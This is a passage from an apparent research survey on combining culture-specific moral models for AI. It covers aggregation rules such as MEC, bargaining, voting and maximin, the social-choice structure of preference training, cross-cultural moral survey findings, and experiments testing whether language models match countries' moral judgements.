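Even so, some reasonable requirements conflict. One might want models in symmetrical positions to have equal weight, nearly identical models to have nearly equal weight, and a tight cluster to have the same total weight however many models it contains. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that no method can meet all three requirements. If one model is far from a cluster of three, the cluster should have half the weight. If the three are equally far apart, each should have a sixth. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the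 third, those two count as one, so each should have an eighth and the third a quarter. As the cluster shrinks until all three models are practically the same, these two arrangements become almost indistinguishable, yet the third model's weight is a sixth in one and a quarter in the other. Berriaud and Wattenhofer drop the fixed total and require only that adding a copy of a model leaves the weights of distant models almost unchanged.

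### Voting, bargaining, parliaments and floors

Another of Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley problems includes a compromise, which makes it useful for comparing the main alternatives to MEC. The agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or let it hit everyone on the main track. The table again assumes equal credences and ten people on the main track.

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | MEC total | Product of gains |
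|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −0.27 | 0 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 | 0.49 | 24 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −0.21 | 0 |

The MEC totals use normalised scores with the mean subtracted. MEC selects the option of diverting the trolley here, and would do so for any credence in utilitarianism between about 23 and 88 per cent.

Ecoffet and Lehman's rival method, Nash voting, represents each theory by a learning agent. Every agent has the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions, and credence scales the votes. In a single decision, each agent spends its whole budget on its favourite action. The theory with more credence therefore determines the outcome, however many people are on the track, and the system essentially never diverts the trolley. The results improved somewhat when the agents faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing how serious the second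 would be, since they then saved votes for it. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but have not proved, that Nash voting satisfies independence but can violate unanimity. They also had trouble getting the agents to settle on stable strategies.

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose bargaining, in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Their starting point is John Nash's solution to the problem of two people dividing the gains from a deal. Each theory's gain from an option is its score minus its score at the disagreement point, meaning what happens if the parties reach no deal. The rule picks the option with the highest product of gains, with each gain raised to the power of the theory's credence:

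(CW₁(A) − d₁)^C₁ × … × (CWₙ(A) − dₙ)^Cₙ

Multiplying one theory's scores by a thousand multiplies every product by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change and the theories don't need a common unit. Using a product also favours balanced options, because an option that leaves one side with no gain scores zero.

The result then depends on the disagreement point, which is what happens if the sides fail to agree. The last column of the table (which omits the equal exponents because they don't affect the order) assumes that each side then gets its worst outcome. If failing to agree instead means doing nothing, deontology gets its best outcome without a deal. No deal can improve on that for deontology, so the agent does nothing. If the sides were cultures, a default of inaction would give a veto to any culture whose morality favours leaving things as they are.

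The moral parliament, which Nick Bostrom described in 2009, is a looser method. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote. A delegation can concede a question that matters little under its theory in exchange for support on one that matters a great deal. To stop a bare majority from winning everything, Bostrom has the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, though in fact the option with the most votes always wins. This deception may work on imaginary delegates, but real communities would soon discover it. There is also no theorem for the parliament, because its outcome depends on how one models the negotiations.

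Maximin protects the worst-off group by choosing the option whose lowest score from any culture is highest. Splitting a model into exact copies never changes the lowest score, so it doesn't affect maximin's choice, whatever the weights. But maximin needs scores with comparable levels, and one extreme model can determine the choice. It is also very sensitive to normalisation. For P, Q and R, it picks x with the raw scores but z, which came last under MEC, with the normalised scores.

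Rules that favour an even spread also need better data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one answer worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but both maximin and a rule based on the product of everyone's values would choose the first. If each person has compared only one pair of answers, the data can't distinguish an indifferent population from a strongly divided one, since both produce a 50–50 result. Two comparisons per person can be enough, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences. Anyone collecting data for culture models would have to plan for the extra comparisons before choosing the rule.

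### Weights that change with the option

The proof that MEC keeps unanimity assumes that each theory has one weight for the whole decision, so it fails for Szabo and Modgil's weights, which can differ between options. In their worked example, the firefighting robot has very little computing power, and both theories score saving the insulin above saving the patient. Ordinary utilitarianism scores the insulin at 1 and the patient at 0. Under the other theory, the robot follows moral rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it doesn't. This theory scores the insulin at 4 and the patient, who is covered by a rule about saving lives, at 3.

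The initial credences are 0.6 and 0.4. Predictions are unreliable for a robot this limited, but the rule about saving lives requires none. For the patient, the adjusted credences are therefore about 0.13 and 0.87, while for the insulin they stay the same. The totals are

insulin: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2

patient: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61

and the robot saves the patient.

The theorem covers any rule that meets two conditions. The first is that circumstances can shift the credences for each option to any values. The second is that whenever at least one theory scores option A higher than some other theory scores option B, some set of credences ranks A above B. Both proposed ways of adjusting credences meet the first condition, and MEC meets the second.

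Szabo and Modgil compare this to admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, a standard illustration of Simpson's paradox. Women had the higher admission rate in most of the largest departments, but men had the higher rate overall because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Similarly, the robot's total for the insulin gives more weight to the theory with low scores, and its total for the patient gives more weight to the theory with high scores. They conclude that rules that ignore context are incomplete.

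The comparison is weak because an admission rate has a natural zero and choiceworthiness often doesn't. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that adding a constant to all of a theory's scores usually leaves the theory unchanged. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores makes them 1 and 0, changes the totals to 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient, and removes the paradox. So unless the zero points mean something, this example reflects a choice of scale. Subtracting each theory's mean score prevents the paradox when there are two options, but it can still occur with three. A developer who distrusts a culture's model on some topic can avoid the paradox by lowering that model's weight for the whole question rather than for single options. Ecoffet and Lehman's proof of unanimity then still holds.

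### The voting rule inside preference training

Chatbot developers already combine conflicting judgements, usually without choosing a rule for doing so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to give each response *y* a score *r(y)*. The usual method assumes that the probability that someone prefers *y* to *y′* is σ(*r(y)* − *r(y′)*), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The chatbot then learns to produce high-scoring responses.

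When people disagree, this procedure ranks responses as a Borda count would, where a response's Borda score is its average probability of beating a randomly drawn alternative. Training stops improving the reward model when each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, ranking responses by reward must give the same order as ranking them by Borda score. Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues gave a version of this result in 2009, and Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for human feedback in 2024. Halpern and colleagues reproduce the proof.

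Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But A wins only 60 per cent of its comparisons, while B wins 70 per cent, because everyone prefers B to C. A model trained on all these comparisons ranks answers by their share of wins, so it puts B first. Many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the minority's as noise. This changes the rule to one that counts pairwise victories, so A comes first.

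A Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, which might suit a moral model or make it bland. Training a culture model on comparisons already applies one aggregation rule before MEC applies another. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that training objectives are implicit voting rules and share their known faults, including sensitivity to copies.

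The match with Borda holds only under ideal conditions, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any response any score. Real reward models score responses by their features. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the trained model can rank one response above another even though everyone prefers the second. Training has to fit one set of weights to all the comparisons, and it may get the unanimous one wrong to fit others better. A model trained on one culture's judgements could therefore contradict a consensus within that culture, even before it is combined with other models. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), researchers have adapted another rule from social choice theory to restore the missing guarantees.

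Newer methods avoid reducing the comparisons to a single score. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of responses that does at least as well as any other mixture when people compare a random draw from each. Social choice theorists call this mixture a maximal lottery. In the hiring case, where majority preferences form a cycle, it would pick A 20 per cent of the time and B and C 40 per cent of the time each.

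Halpern and colleagues report how much average satisfaction each method can lose because comparisons don't show how strongly people feel. The losses depend on η, which measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in value. In the worst case, the best achievable average exceeds the average under standard training by a factor that grows at least in line with η and at most with its square. For maximal lotteries the factor is at most about η/2, and when each person contributes one comparison, no rule can guarantee better. But maximal lotteries can choose between answers at random, so two users who ask the same moral question may get opposite verdicts.

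### Which kinds of equal treatment are compatible

"Privileging no one" could mean any of the conditions in the table below. The table assumes that when a culture splits into identical halves, they divide its weight between them.

| Rule | Respects unanimity | Unaffected by deleting a losing option | Unaffected by splitting a culture | Safe from misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEC with normalisation | Yes | No | Yes | No |
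| Adding comparable scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximin with comparable scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bargaining from a fixed disagreement point | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Following one culture, drawn at random | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last rule, random dictatorship, draws a culture with a probability equal to its weight and adopts its first choice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) presents it as a key example of a family of rules under which nobody gains by misreporting. It meets every condition in the table but has a defect the table does not show. In the trolley problem with the large man, the rule would amount to a coin toss between pushing him and doing nothing, which is worth −5.5 on average by utilitarian standards and −2 by deontological standards. Diverting the trolley is worth −2 and −1, so it is better than the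 coin toss by both standards, but the rule can never choose it because it is neither theory's first choice.

Comparable scores make several kinds of fairness compatible, as the second and third rows show, but someone has to establish that the scores are comparable. Other conflicts don't depend on the scores. Equal say for cultures clashes with equal say for people, as already noted, and the option with the highest total score often isn't the one with the highest minimum score. A culture with equal weight may also never get its way. If three cultures have the same weight and two of them always agree, then under MEC the third loses every yes-or-no question on which it disagrees with them. Under a random draw it would win a third of the time, including on questions that hardly matter to its members. A budget of votes spread over many questions, or a parliament that allows trades, might let it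 win the few questions its members care about most, but only if the system treats those decisions as a series rather than separately.

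## What surveys show about moral differences between and within cultures

Every rule for combining culture models treats a culture as a single voter with one set of scores. This makes sense only if people within a culture agree with one another more than they agree with outsiders. Large surveys find moral differences between countries, but on most questions the differences among people in the same country are larger.

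### The Moral Machine

In June 2016, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened a website called the Moral Machine, where visitors decide what a driverless car with failed brakes should do. In each dilemma, the car can stay on course or swerve, and either choice kills one group of up to five characters and spares another. The groups differ in species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, in whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and in whether pedestrians are crossing legally. The site also varies which group survives if the car stays on course. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues put the number of participants at over 2.3 million.

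Because the site varied these features at random, the team could estimate how much each one changed a character's chance of survival. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Being young rather than old raised the chance of survival by 49 percentage points. Visitors also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly. Nearly half a million visitors gave their age, sex, education, income, politics and religious views, and none of these traits reversed any of the nine preferences.

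The team then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. People in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for women and fit characters, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. People in all three clusters favoured pedestrians slightly and law-abiding people moderately, to about the same extent.

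These clusters can make the contrasts look sharper than they are. The team standardised the nine preferences before grouping the countries, so a preference that varies little between countries counted as much as one that varies widely. Countries with a weaker preference for the young still favoured them over the old.

The sample is also unrepresentative. Visitors chose to take part, and the site's ten languages did not include Hindi, Indonesian or Swahili. Awad and colleagues describe their sample as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy population interested in driverless cars. If such people differ less between countries than the general population does, the results understate the differences between countries. However, the results agree fairly well with those from better samples. Countries whose values differ more from those of the United States in the World Values Survey also tend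 to differ more from it in their Moral Machine choices, with a correlation of 0.49.

The same website offered the classic trolley problem. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people and estimates that a third of them were young, college-educated men. On average across countries, 81 per cent would divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, 72 per cent would divert it if the one person's body is what stops it, and 51 per cent would push a large man in front of it. Acceptance fell in this order in all 42 countries, but its level varied. Because the average for pushing the man is so close to 50 per cent, a small difference between two countries can put their majorities on opposite sides. Two culture models that return only "right" or "wrong" could then contradict each other even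 though their populations' answers are nearly the same.

### Values and moral foundations

The World Values Survey has interviewed samples meant to represent national populations since 1981. Its seven rounds cover 450,869 people in 105 countries. It asks, for example, whether divorce or euthanasia can be justified and which qualities children should learn. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel based a well-known map of the world's cultures on the survey. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression (*The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries*).

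*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) compared answers to 40 of the survey's questions in 76 countries. Countries moved further apart over time on 27 of the questions. Divergence increased most on homosexuality, euthanasia, obedience in children, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the spread of country averages grew by 141 per cent between the first round and the last. When the survey first reached Australia and Pakistan, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest round, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did. Most of the divergence happened in the first five rounds.

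A model of a culture's moral views can go out of date as those views change. Between 2000 and 2020, Canadians' average rating of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale of how justifiable they considered it. A model trained on the 2000 answers would underestimate Canadians' acceptance of homosexuality in 2020.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a more theoretical instrument used by psychologists, measures how much people care about a few basic moral concerns. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) presented a revised version. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) It has six statements for each of six concerns: care for those who suffer, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. The purity statements cover, for example, chastity and treating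 the body as sacred.

Atari and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 3,902 people in 19 countries, in their local languages. People in countries culturally further from the United States scored higher on all six concerns. The correlation between cultural distance and score was 0.43 for purity and no higher than 0.25 for the others.

Comparing such scores assumes that people with the same attitude would give the same answers wherever they live. Atari and colleagues tested this statistically, and the questionnaire passed for every concern except purity. People in Argentina and Chile, in particular, answered some purity statements in distinctive ways. Purity, the concern that differs most between countries, is therefore also the one measured least reliably.

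The test would not detect a national habit that lowers every answer equally, because the resulting scores would look the same as those from a weaker concern. Japan has the lowest average on five of the six concerns, including care. Japanese respondents may care less about suffering than the other respondents do, or they may avoid strong agreement with any statement.

### How much variation lies between countries

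Atari and colleagues published each country's mean and standard deviation, which together show how much of the variation lies between countries and how much within them. If every country counts equally, the total variance is the variance of the country means plus the average variance within countries. For purity, these are 0.28 and 0.66, so about 30 per cent of the variance is between countries and 70 per cent is within them.

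| Concern | Lowest country mean | Highest country mean | Variance between countries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.03 (Japan) | 4.38 (Egypt) | 14 |
| Equality | 2.27 (Japan) | 3.56 (Egypt) | 10 |
| Proportionality | 3.14 (Japan) | 4.37 (Egypt) | 14 |
| Loyalty | 2.66 (Japan) | 4.42 (Egypt) | 18 |
| Authority | 2.67 (Japan) | 4.21 (Nigeria) | 17 |
| Purity | 2.51 (Ireland) | 4.19 (Egypt) | 30 |

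Some of the variation within countries is measurement error, and correcting for it would raise these shares by one to four percentage points. Excluding Japan has a larger effect, lowering the share to about 7 per cent for care and 8 per cent for authority but leaving purity at 29 per cent.

Egypt has the highest mean score for purity and Ireland the lowest. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Irish person would have a higher purity score than a randomly chosen Egyptian about 7 per cent of the time. For equality, the Irish person would score higher about 32 per cent of the time. Nationality therefore predicts people's views on chastity much better than their views on the distribution of money.

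Geneticists face a similar question when they ask how much of a species' variation lies between its populations. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, adapted their measure, the fixation index, to culture. For one yes-or-no question and two populations of equal size, the index is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂)² / [4*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)]

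where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares answering yes and *p̄* is their average. It is 0 if both populations answer alike, and 1 if everyone in one says yes and everyone in the other says no. Muthukrishna and colleagues applied the index to many questions at once, using World Values Survey answers from 170,247 people in 85 countries.

*Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence* used the cultural distance index to compare the United States with the home countries of international students at an American business school. The distances ranged from 0.025 to 0.192. If opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split across two countries combined, a distance of 0.025 means that 58 per cent say yes in one country and 42 per cent in the other, while a distance of 0.192 means 72 and 28 per cent. So even for the most distant of these countries, about four fifths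 of the variation lies within the two populations.

Small differences between countries on individual survey questions can still add up. *Machine Learning Culture* measures cultural distance by how accurately a classifier can tell which of two countries a survey respondent comes from. Each answer gives only a slight clue, but the classifier can combine dozens of them. National cultures can therefore have quite distinct overall patterns of answers even though their members overlap widely on any one question. A moral model usually has to answer one question at a time, so this overlap matters more for its verdicts than the overall pattern does.

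Differences within a country can also be about as large as those between neighbouring countries. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, selected to cover different ages, sexes, regions and ethnic groups. On a standard questionnaire about basic values, demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, compared with 0.354 between cultures. Chance probably inflates the within-culture figure somewhat, because each culture had fewer than 200 participants and the groups within it were smaller still.

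### Averages that describe few people

Suppose 55 per cent of a country's people rate euthanasia at 1 on a 10-point scale, meaning never justifiable, and 45 per cent rate it at 9. The average is 4.6, a view that nobody holds. A second country where everyone answers 4 or 5 could have the same average, and models trained on average ratings would treat the two countries alike. In real data, Jackson and Medvedev found that countries whose citizens disagree more tend to be closer to the world average. They suggest that India and South Africa may resemble other countries partly because averaging hides their internal divisions.

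Training on the majority's answer avoids middling averages but can misdescribe most people in another way, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1976. The table shows whether each of five equal-sized groups in an invented country considers three practices acceptable.

| Group | Divorce | Euthanasia | Prostitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No | Yes |
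| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model trained on the majority's answer to each question accepts all three practices. But groups 1, 2 and 3, who together make up 60 per cent of the population, each disagree with it on two of the three questions.

### Classes found in people's choices

If nationality explains so little, a developer could look for moral groups in the data first and decide afterwards which models to build. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus took this approach in 2021 in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, with a latent class choice model that sorts people by their choices. If class *k* makes up a share *s*ₖ of the population and chooses option A with probability *P*ₖ(A), then a randomly chosen person picks A with probability

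*P*(A) = *s*₁*P*₁(A) + … + *s*ₙ*P*ₙ(A)

A computer searches for the shares and preferences that make the observed choices most likely. The analyst repeats this for different numbers of classes and usually keeps the number after which adding more hardly improves the fit.

Martinho and colleagues imagine a society where AI systems choose transport policies. One system follows a single set of moral preferences, while the other takes the different classes into account. The two systems sometimes choose different policies.

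The method estimates each class's preferences and its share of the population, which developers can use as the class's weight. If most moral variation lies within countries, similar classes might appear in many countries in different proportions. A handful of class models might then represent people better than a hundred national ones.

However, the latent classes depend on which questions the analyst asks, and people don't know which class they belong to. They therefore can't organize to object when a model misrepresents their class's views, as a religious community can when a model misrepresents its teachings.

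Better models of the groups also don't guarantee a better combined answer. In the invented country, a latent class analysis with enough data would separate the 40 per cent who accept everything from the three smaller groups. But if the developer weights the resulting models by group size and combines them one question at a time, the combined answer to all three questions is still yes, and each person in the other 60 per cent still disagrees with two of those answers.

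*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* takes a related approach, building a moral profile for each of 51,122 Moral Machine users by counting how often their choices followed the principles of several ethical theories. It leaves out characters' sex, fitness and social status because the theories don't distinguish people on those grounds. But strong preferences for women and fit people are among the most distinctive features of the Southern cluster, so this method discards some of the differences that culture models are supposed to capture.

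### Nation, language, religion or region

Most surveys report results by country because governments, censuses and polling firms are organized that way. Atari and colleagues say researchers should stop conflating countries with cultures, as they have traditionally done. Other ways of grouping people produce different lists of cultures.

Language doesn't match the moral groupings well, though it is convenient for AI developers because text comes sorted by language. In the Moral Machine data, Spain is in the Western cluster with Portugal, while Spanish-speaking Latin America is in the Southern one. The three clusters also reappeared when the team used only participants who relied on the pictures and didn't open the written descriptions.

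Religion explains more of the variance on some questions. Atari and colleagues report average scores for Muslims, Christians and people with no religion. Estimated from these averages, differences between these three groups account for about 29 per cent of the variance in purity, almost as much as differences between 19 countries do. They account for about 14 per cent for loyalty and authority, and no more than 5 per cent for the other three concerns. However, religion and country are hard to separate in this sample because most of its Muslims probably live in the four Arab countries it covers.

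Values also differ by religion within the same country. *A Threat to the Occident?* compares Muslim immigrants in four Western European countries with native-born Christians and non-religious people. In all four, the non-religious people attached the least importance to tradition, conformity and security. Muslims valued these more than Christians did. One model per country would blend these groups. Dividing the models by religion instead would group Muslims in Belgium and Sweden with those in Indonesia.

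Grouping countries by region is no more reliable, because the groups change depending on what a survey asks. Japan and Saudi Arabia are both in the Moral Machine's Eastern cluster, but they are far apart on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, with loyalty scores of 2.66 and 4.20. According to the trolley problem study, responses also vary widely within Asia, and comparing only the United States with China or Japan exaggerates the contrast between East and West. Jackson and Medvedev found that similar wealth was the strongest predictor of two countries having similar values, although few people would call countries of similar wealth a culture. In the latest survey round, geographical closeness came second and shared religion third.

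Cultures can also be much smaller than countries. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* cites a study by Handley and Mathew that applied the fixation index to four herding peoples within Kenya. Groups that were culturally further apart cooperated less.

Choosing units to minimize the variation within them would lead to one model per person, because dividing a group further can never increase the average variation within its parts and usually reduces it. Statistics can measure how much variation a given division captures, but somebody has to decide how much is enough, and that decision affects which minorities get a model of their own.

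### Stated attitudes and considered judgements

Surveys record what people say about questions that researchers have chosen. Jackson and Medvedev analysed 40 questions, which do not cover all of anyone's values, and they note that the World Values Survey may miss groups such as indigenous peoples. If developers use these answers to train or test models, their training data or tests will have the same gaps.

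General attitudes also predict particular judgements poorly. Yao and colleagues had participants fill in a questionnaire about their basic values and then rank the values that mattered in concrete situations, such as family conflicts. The questionnaire predicted which of two values a person would put first about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Priorities also changed with the topic. Participants gave conformity more weight than independence in matters of law and social justice, but gave independence three times as much weight as conformity in choices about their own lives. A culture model trained on abstract questionnaires would probably miss most of this variation.

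People can also give the same answer for different reasons. Yao and colleagues describe two participants who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The one from Singapore cared mainly about accuracy, and the one from China about public safety and social order. They would probably disagree about a true report that was likely to cause panic, but a survey that recorded only their answers would not show this difference.

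It can also be unclear whether people are reporting their own values or their community's. Yao and colleagues asked participants for both, and the two sets of answers were similar but not identical. Beliefs about what a community thinks can rest on stereotypes or lag behind changes in opinion. Developers have to choose whether a culture model should learn people's own values or the values they think their community holds.

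Even an accurate record of people's opinions can differ from what they would conclude after reflection. Moral Machine visitors could click as quickly as they liked through 13 dilemmas in which it was certain who would die. In 2017, a German government commission spent longer on the same subject and concluded that driverless cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. This rule conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data. Awad and colleagues add that people's preferences may change once driverless cars start killing identifiable people.

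## Experiments on whether a model can learn one culture's morality

Combining culture models makes sense only if each one roughly matches its own culture's judgements. The usual target is a country's average opinion, which may describe few of its people, and a model can fail to match even that. Most experiments compare a model's answers with survey results. They tend to find a closer match for Western countries than for others, though the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers question the model and score its answers.

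### English-language models before and after training on surveys

Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, tested how much models trained almost entirely on English text had learned about moral norms in other cultures. They used average answers from 55 countries on 19 topics in the World Values Survey, and from 40 countries on eight topics in a Pew Research Center survey. The models they tested included OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020).

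To get a moral score, they completed a phrase such as "In Egypt getting a divorce is" with an approving and a disapproving ending, and compared how probable the model made the last word of each:

score = log P(last word, approving) − log P(last word, disapproving)

They averaged this over five pairs of endings, such as "right" and "wrong", and then correlated the scores with the survey averages across all combinations of country and topic. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

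GPT-3 scored 0.41 on the World Values Survey and 0.50 on the Pew data, while the largest GPT-2 scored 0.21 and 0.47. GPT-3 scored higher, at 0.85, on a list of simple norms, such as not killing people, that English speakers had rated without reference to any country.

The models did better on rich Western countries than on other countries. GPT-3's scores overstated how acceptable people in other countries find wife-beating, political violence and suicide, and understated how acceptable people in rich Western countries find homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage. Ramezani and Xu could not tell whether the English training text lacked information about other countries or contained mainly what outsiders wrote about them.

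They then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on survey answers, written as sentences about what a person in a given country believes. They used three ways of choosing which data to hold back for testing.

| Survey | What the test contained | Correlation before training | Correlation after training | Correlation with English speakers' norms after training (0.80 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | New pairings of familiar countries and topics | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
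| World Values Survey | New countries | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| World Values Survey | New topics | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Pew | New pairings of familiar countries and topics | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Pew | New countries | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Pew | New topics | −0.15 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

The gains are large for a model with only 117 million parameters, although it still did better on Western countries, by a smaller margin. The training also made the model match the norms of English speakers less well. That matters more for a single model that has to serve everyone than for a set of culture models, where a separate model can represent English speakers. However, Ramezani and Xu trained one model for all countries and told it which country to answer for, so their result supports training on surveys but doesn't show that each culture needs its own model.

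These correlations can also overstate how much a model has learned about any one culture. People nearly everywhere condemn theft more than divorce, so a model that has learned only the world's average view of each topic will correlate well with the ratings in every country. In this invented example, ratings run from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable).

| | Theft | Divorce | Drinking alcohol |
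|---|---|---|---|
| People in country A | −0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| People in country B | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Model's score for both countries | −0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The model gives both countries the same scores, so it contains no information about how they differ. Its correlation with the six ratings is still 0.87, which is higher than any result in the table above. The same problem can arise with real data. Ramezani and Xu report that European and North American ratings in the World Values Survey correlate at 0.94, so a model that copied North American opinion would appear to predict European ratings as a whole very well.

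The trained models learned some real differences between countries. On new pairings of familiar countries and topics, their scores varied most between countries on the topics where real opinion varies most, with correlations of 0.89 for the World Values Survey and 0.94 for Pew. GPT-3 without extra training failed this test, and its scores made stealing look more controversial than abortion.

### Answering as the average citizen of 48 countries

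The easiest way to get a culture model is to ask a chatbot to answer as someone from that culture. Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari tested this method for 48 countries in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, March 2026). They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each country would answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers six moral concerns.

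*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the team asked the models for each estimate ten times and compared the results with answers from 90,802 people, adjusted for each country's mix of ages and sexes. The models overestimated overall moral concern in the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity and equality. Earlier surveys found that moral concern is higher in countries culturally further from the United States, so these errors shrink a real difference and may even reverse it.

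To measure the size of the error for a country, the team used the Euclidean distance between the six estimates, *m*, and the six human averages, *h*:

*d* = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₆ − *h*₆)²]

On the questionnaire's five-point scale, a model that was off by half a point on every concern would have a distance of about 1.2. The distances were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) also single out the Middle East in a conference summary of the work, *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*

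Several checks make it unlikely that the pattern comes from one questionnaire or one company's models. The team ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro. They also repeated the comparison with a questionnaire based on a different theory, which treats morality as a set of strategies for cooperation, using data from 63 countries. Errors were again large for non-Western countries.

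The main human sample came from the internet and may over-represent educated and globally connected people. Also, if people in a country tend to agree readily with survey statements, a model that missed this habit would underestimate the country's scores without necessarily misjudging its morality.

The models are also old. The researchers say in the Argentine newspaper *La Nación* that they queried the models in 2024 and that it is unclear whether newer ones make the same errors. OpenAI has released several generations since then.

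In a combined system, an error that shifts all of a model's scores equally would do little harm, because MEC's ranking would stay the same. Uneven errors matter more. For example, a model of Moroccan morality that underestimates purity relative to care may misrank the options, and the aggregation rule cannot recover what the model left out.

### Results that depend on the scoring method

In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) applied Ramezani and Xu's method to about 20 models, without training any of them on moral or cultural data. The table shows some of the resulting correlations.

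| Model | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 | −0.26 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | −0.33 | −0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Models trained to follow instructions often did better, but size alone did not help, since a nine-billion-parameter model beat two with 70 billion. GPT-4o also did no better than the older GPT-3.5 on the World Values Survey. Comparisons across the whole table are risky because GPT-4o was scored differently. For that model, OpenAI doesn't provide the probabilities that the method needs, so the team prompted it to give a number between −1 and 1.

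The results conflict with earlier ones even for the same model. For GPT-2 Large, Ramezani and Xu found correlations of 0.21 and 0.47 on the same two surveys, where Mohammadi and colleagues found 0.01 and −0.26. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, tested whether GPT-2 Medium's scores vary most on the topics that divide countries most in the World Values Survey. It found a correlation of −0.20, where Ramezani and Xu had found 0.73.

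The differences presumably come from procedural details. For example, Mohammadi and colleagues used two phrasings of each prompt and recorded missing survey answers as zero on a scale from 1 to 10. If those zeros entered the averages, countries where many people declined to answer would look stricter than they are. When such choices can reverse the sign of a result, a weak correlation is poor evidence of what a model contains.

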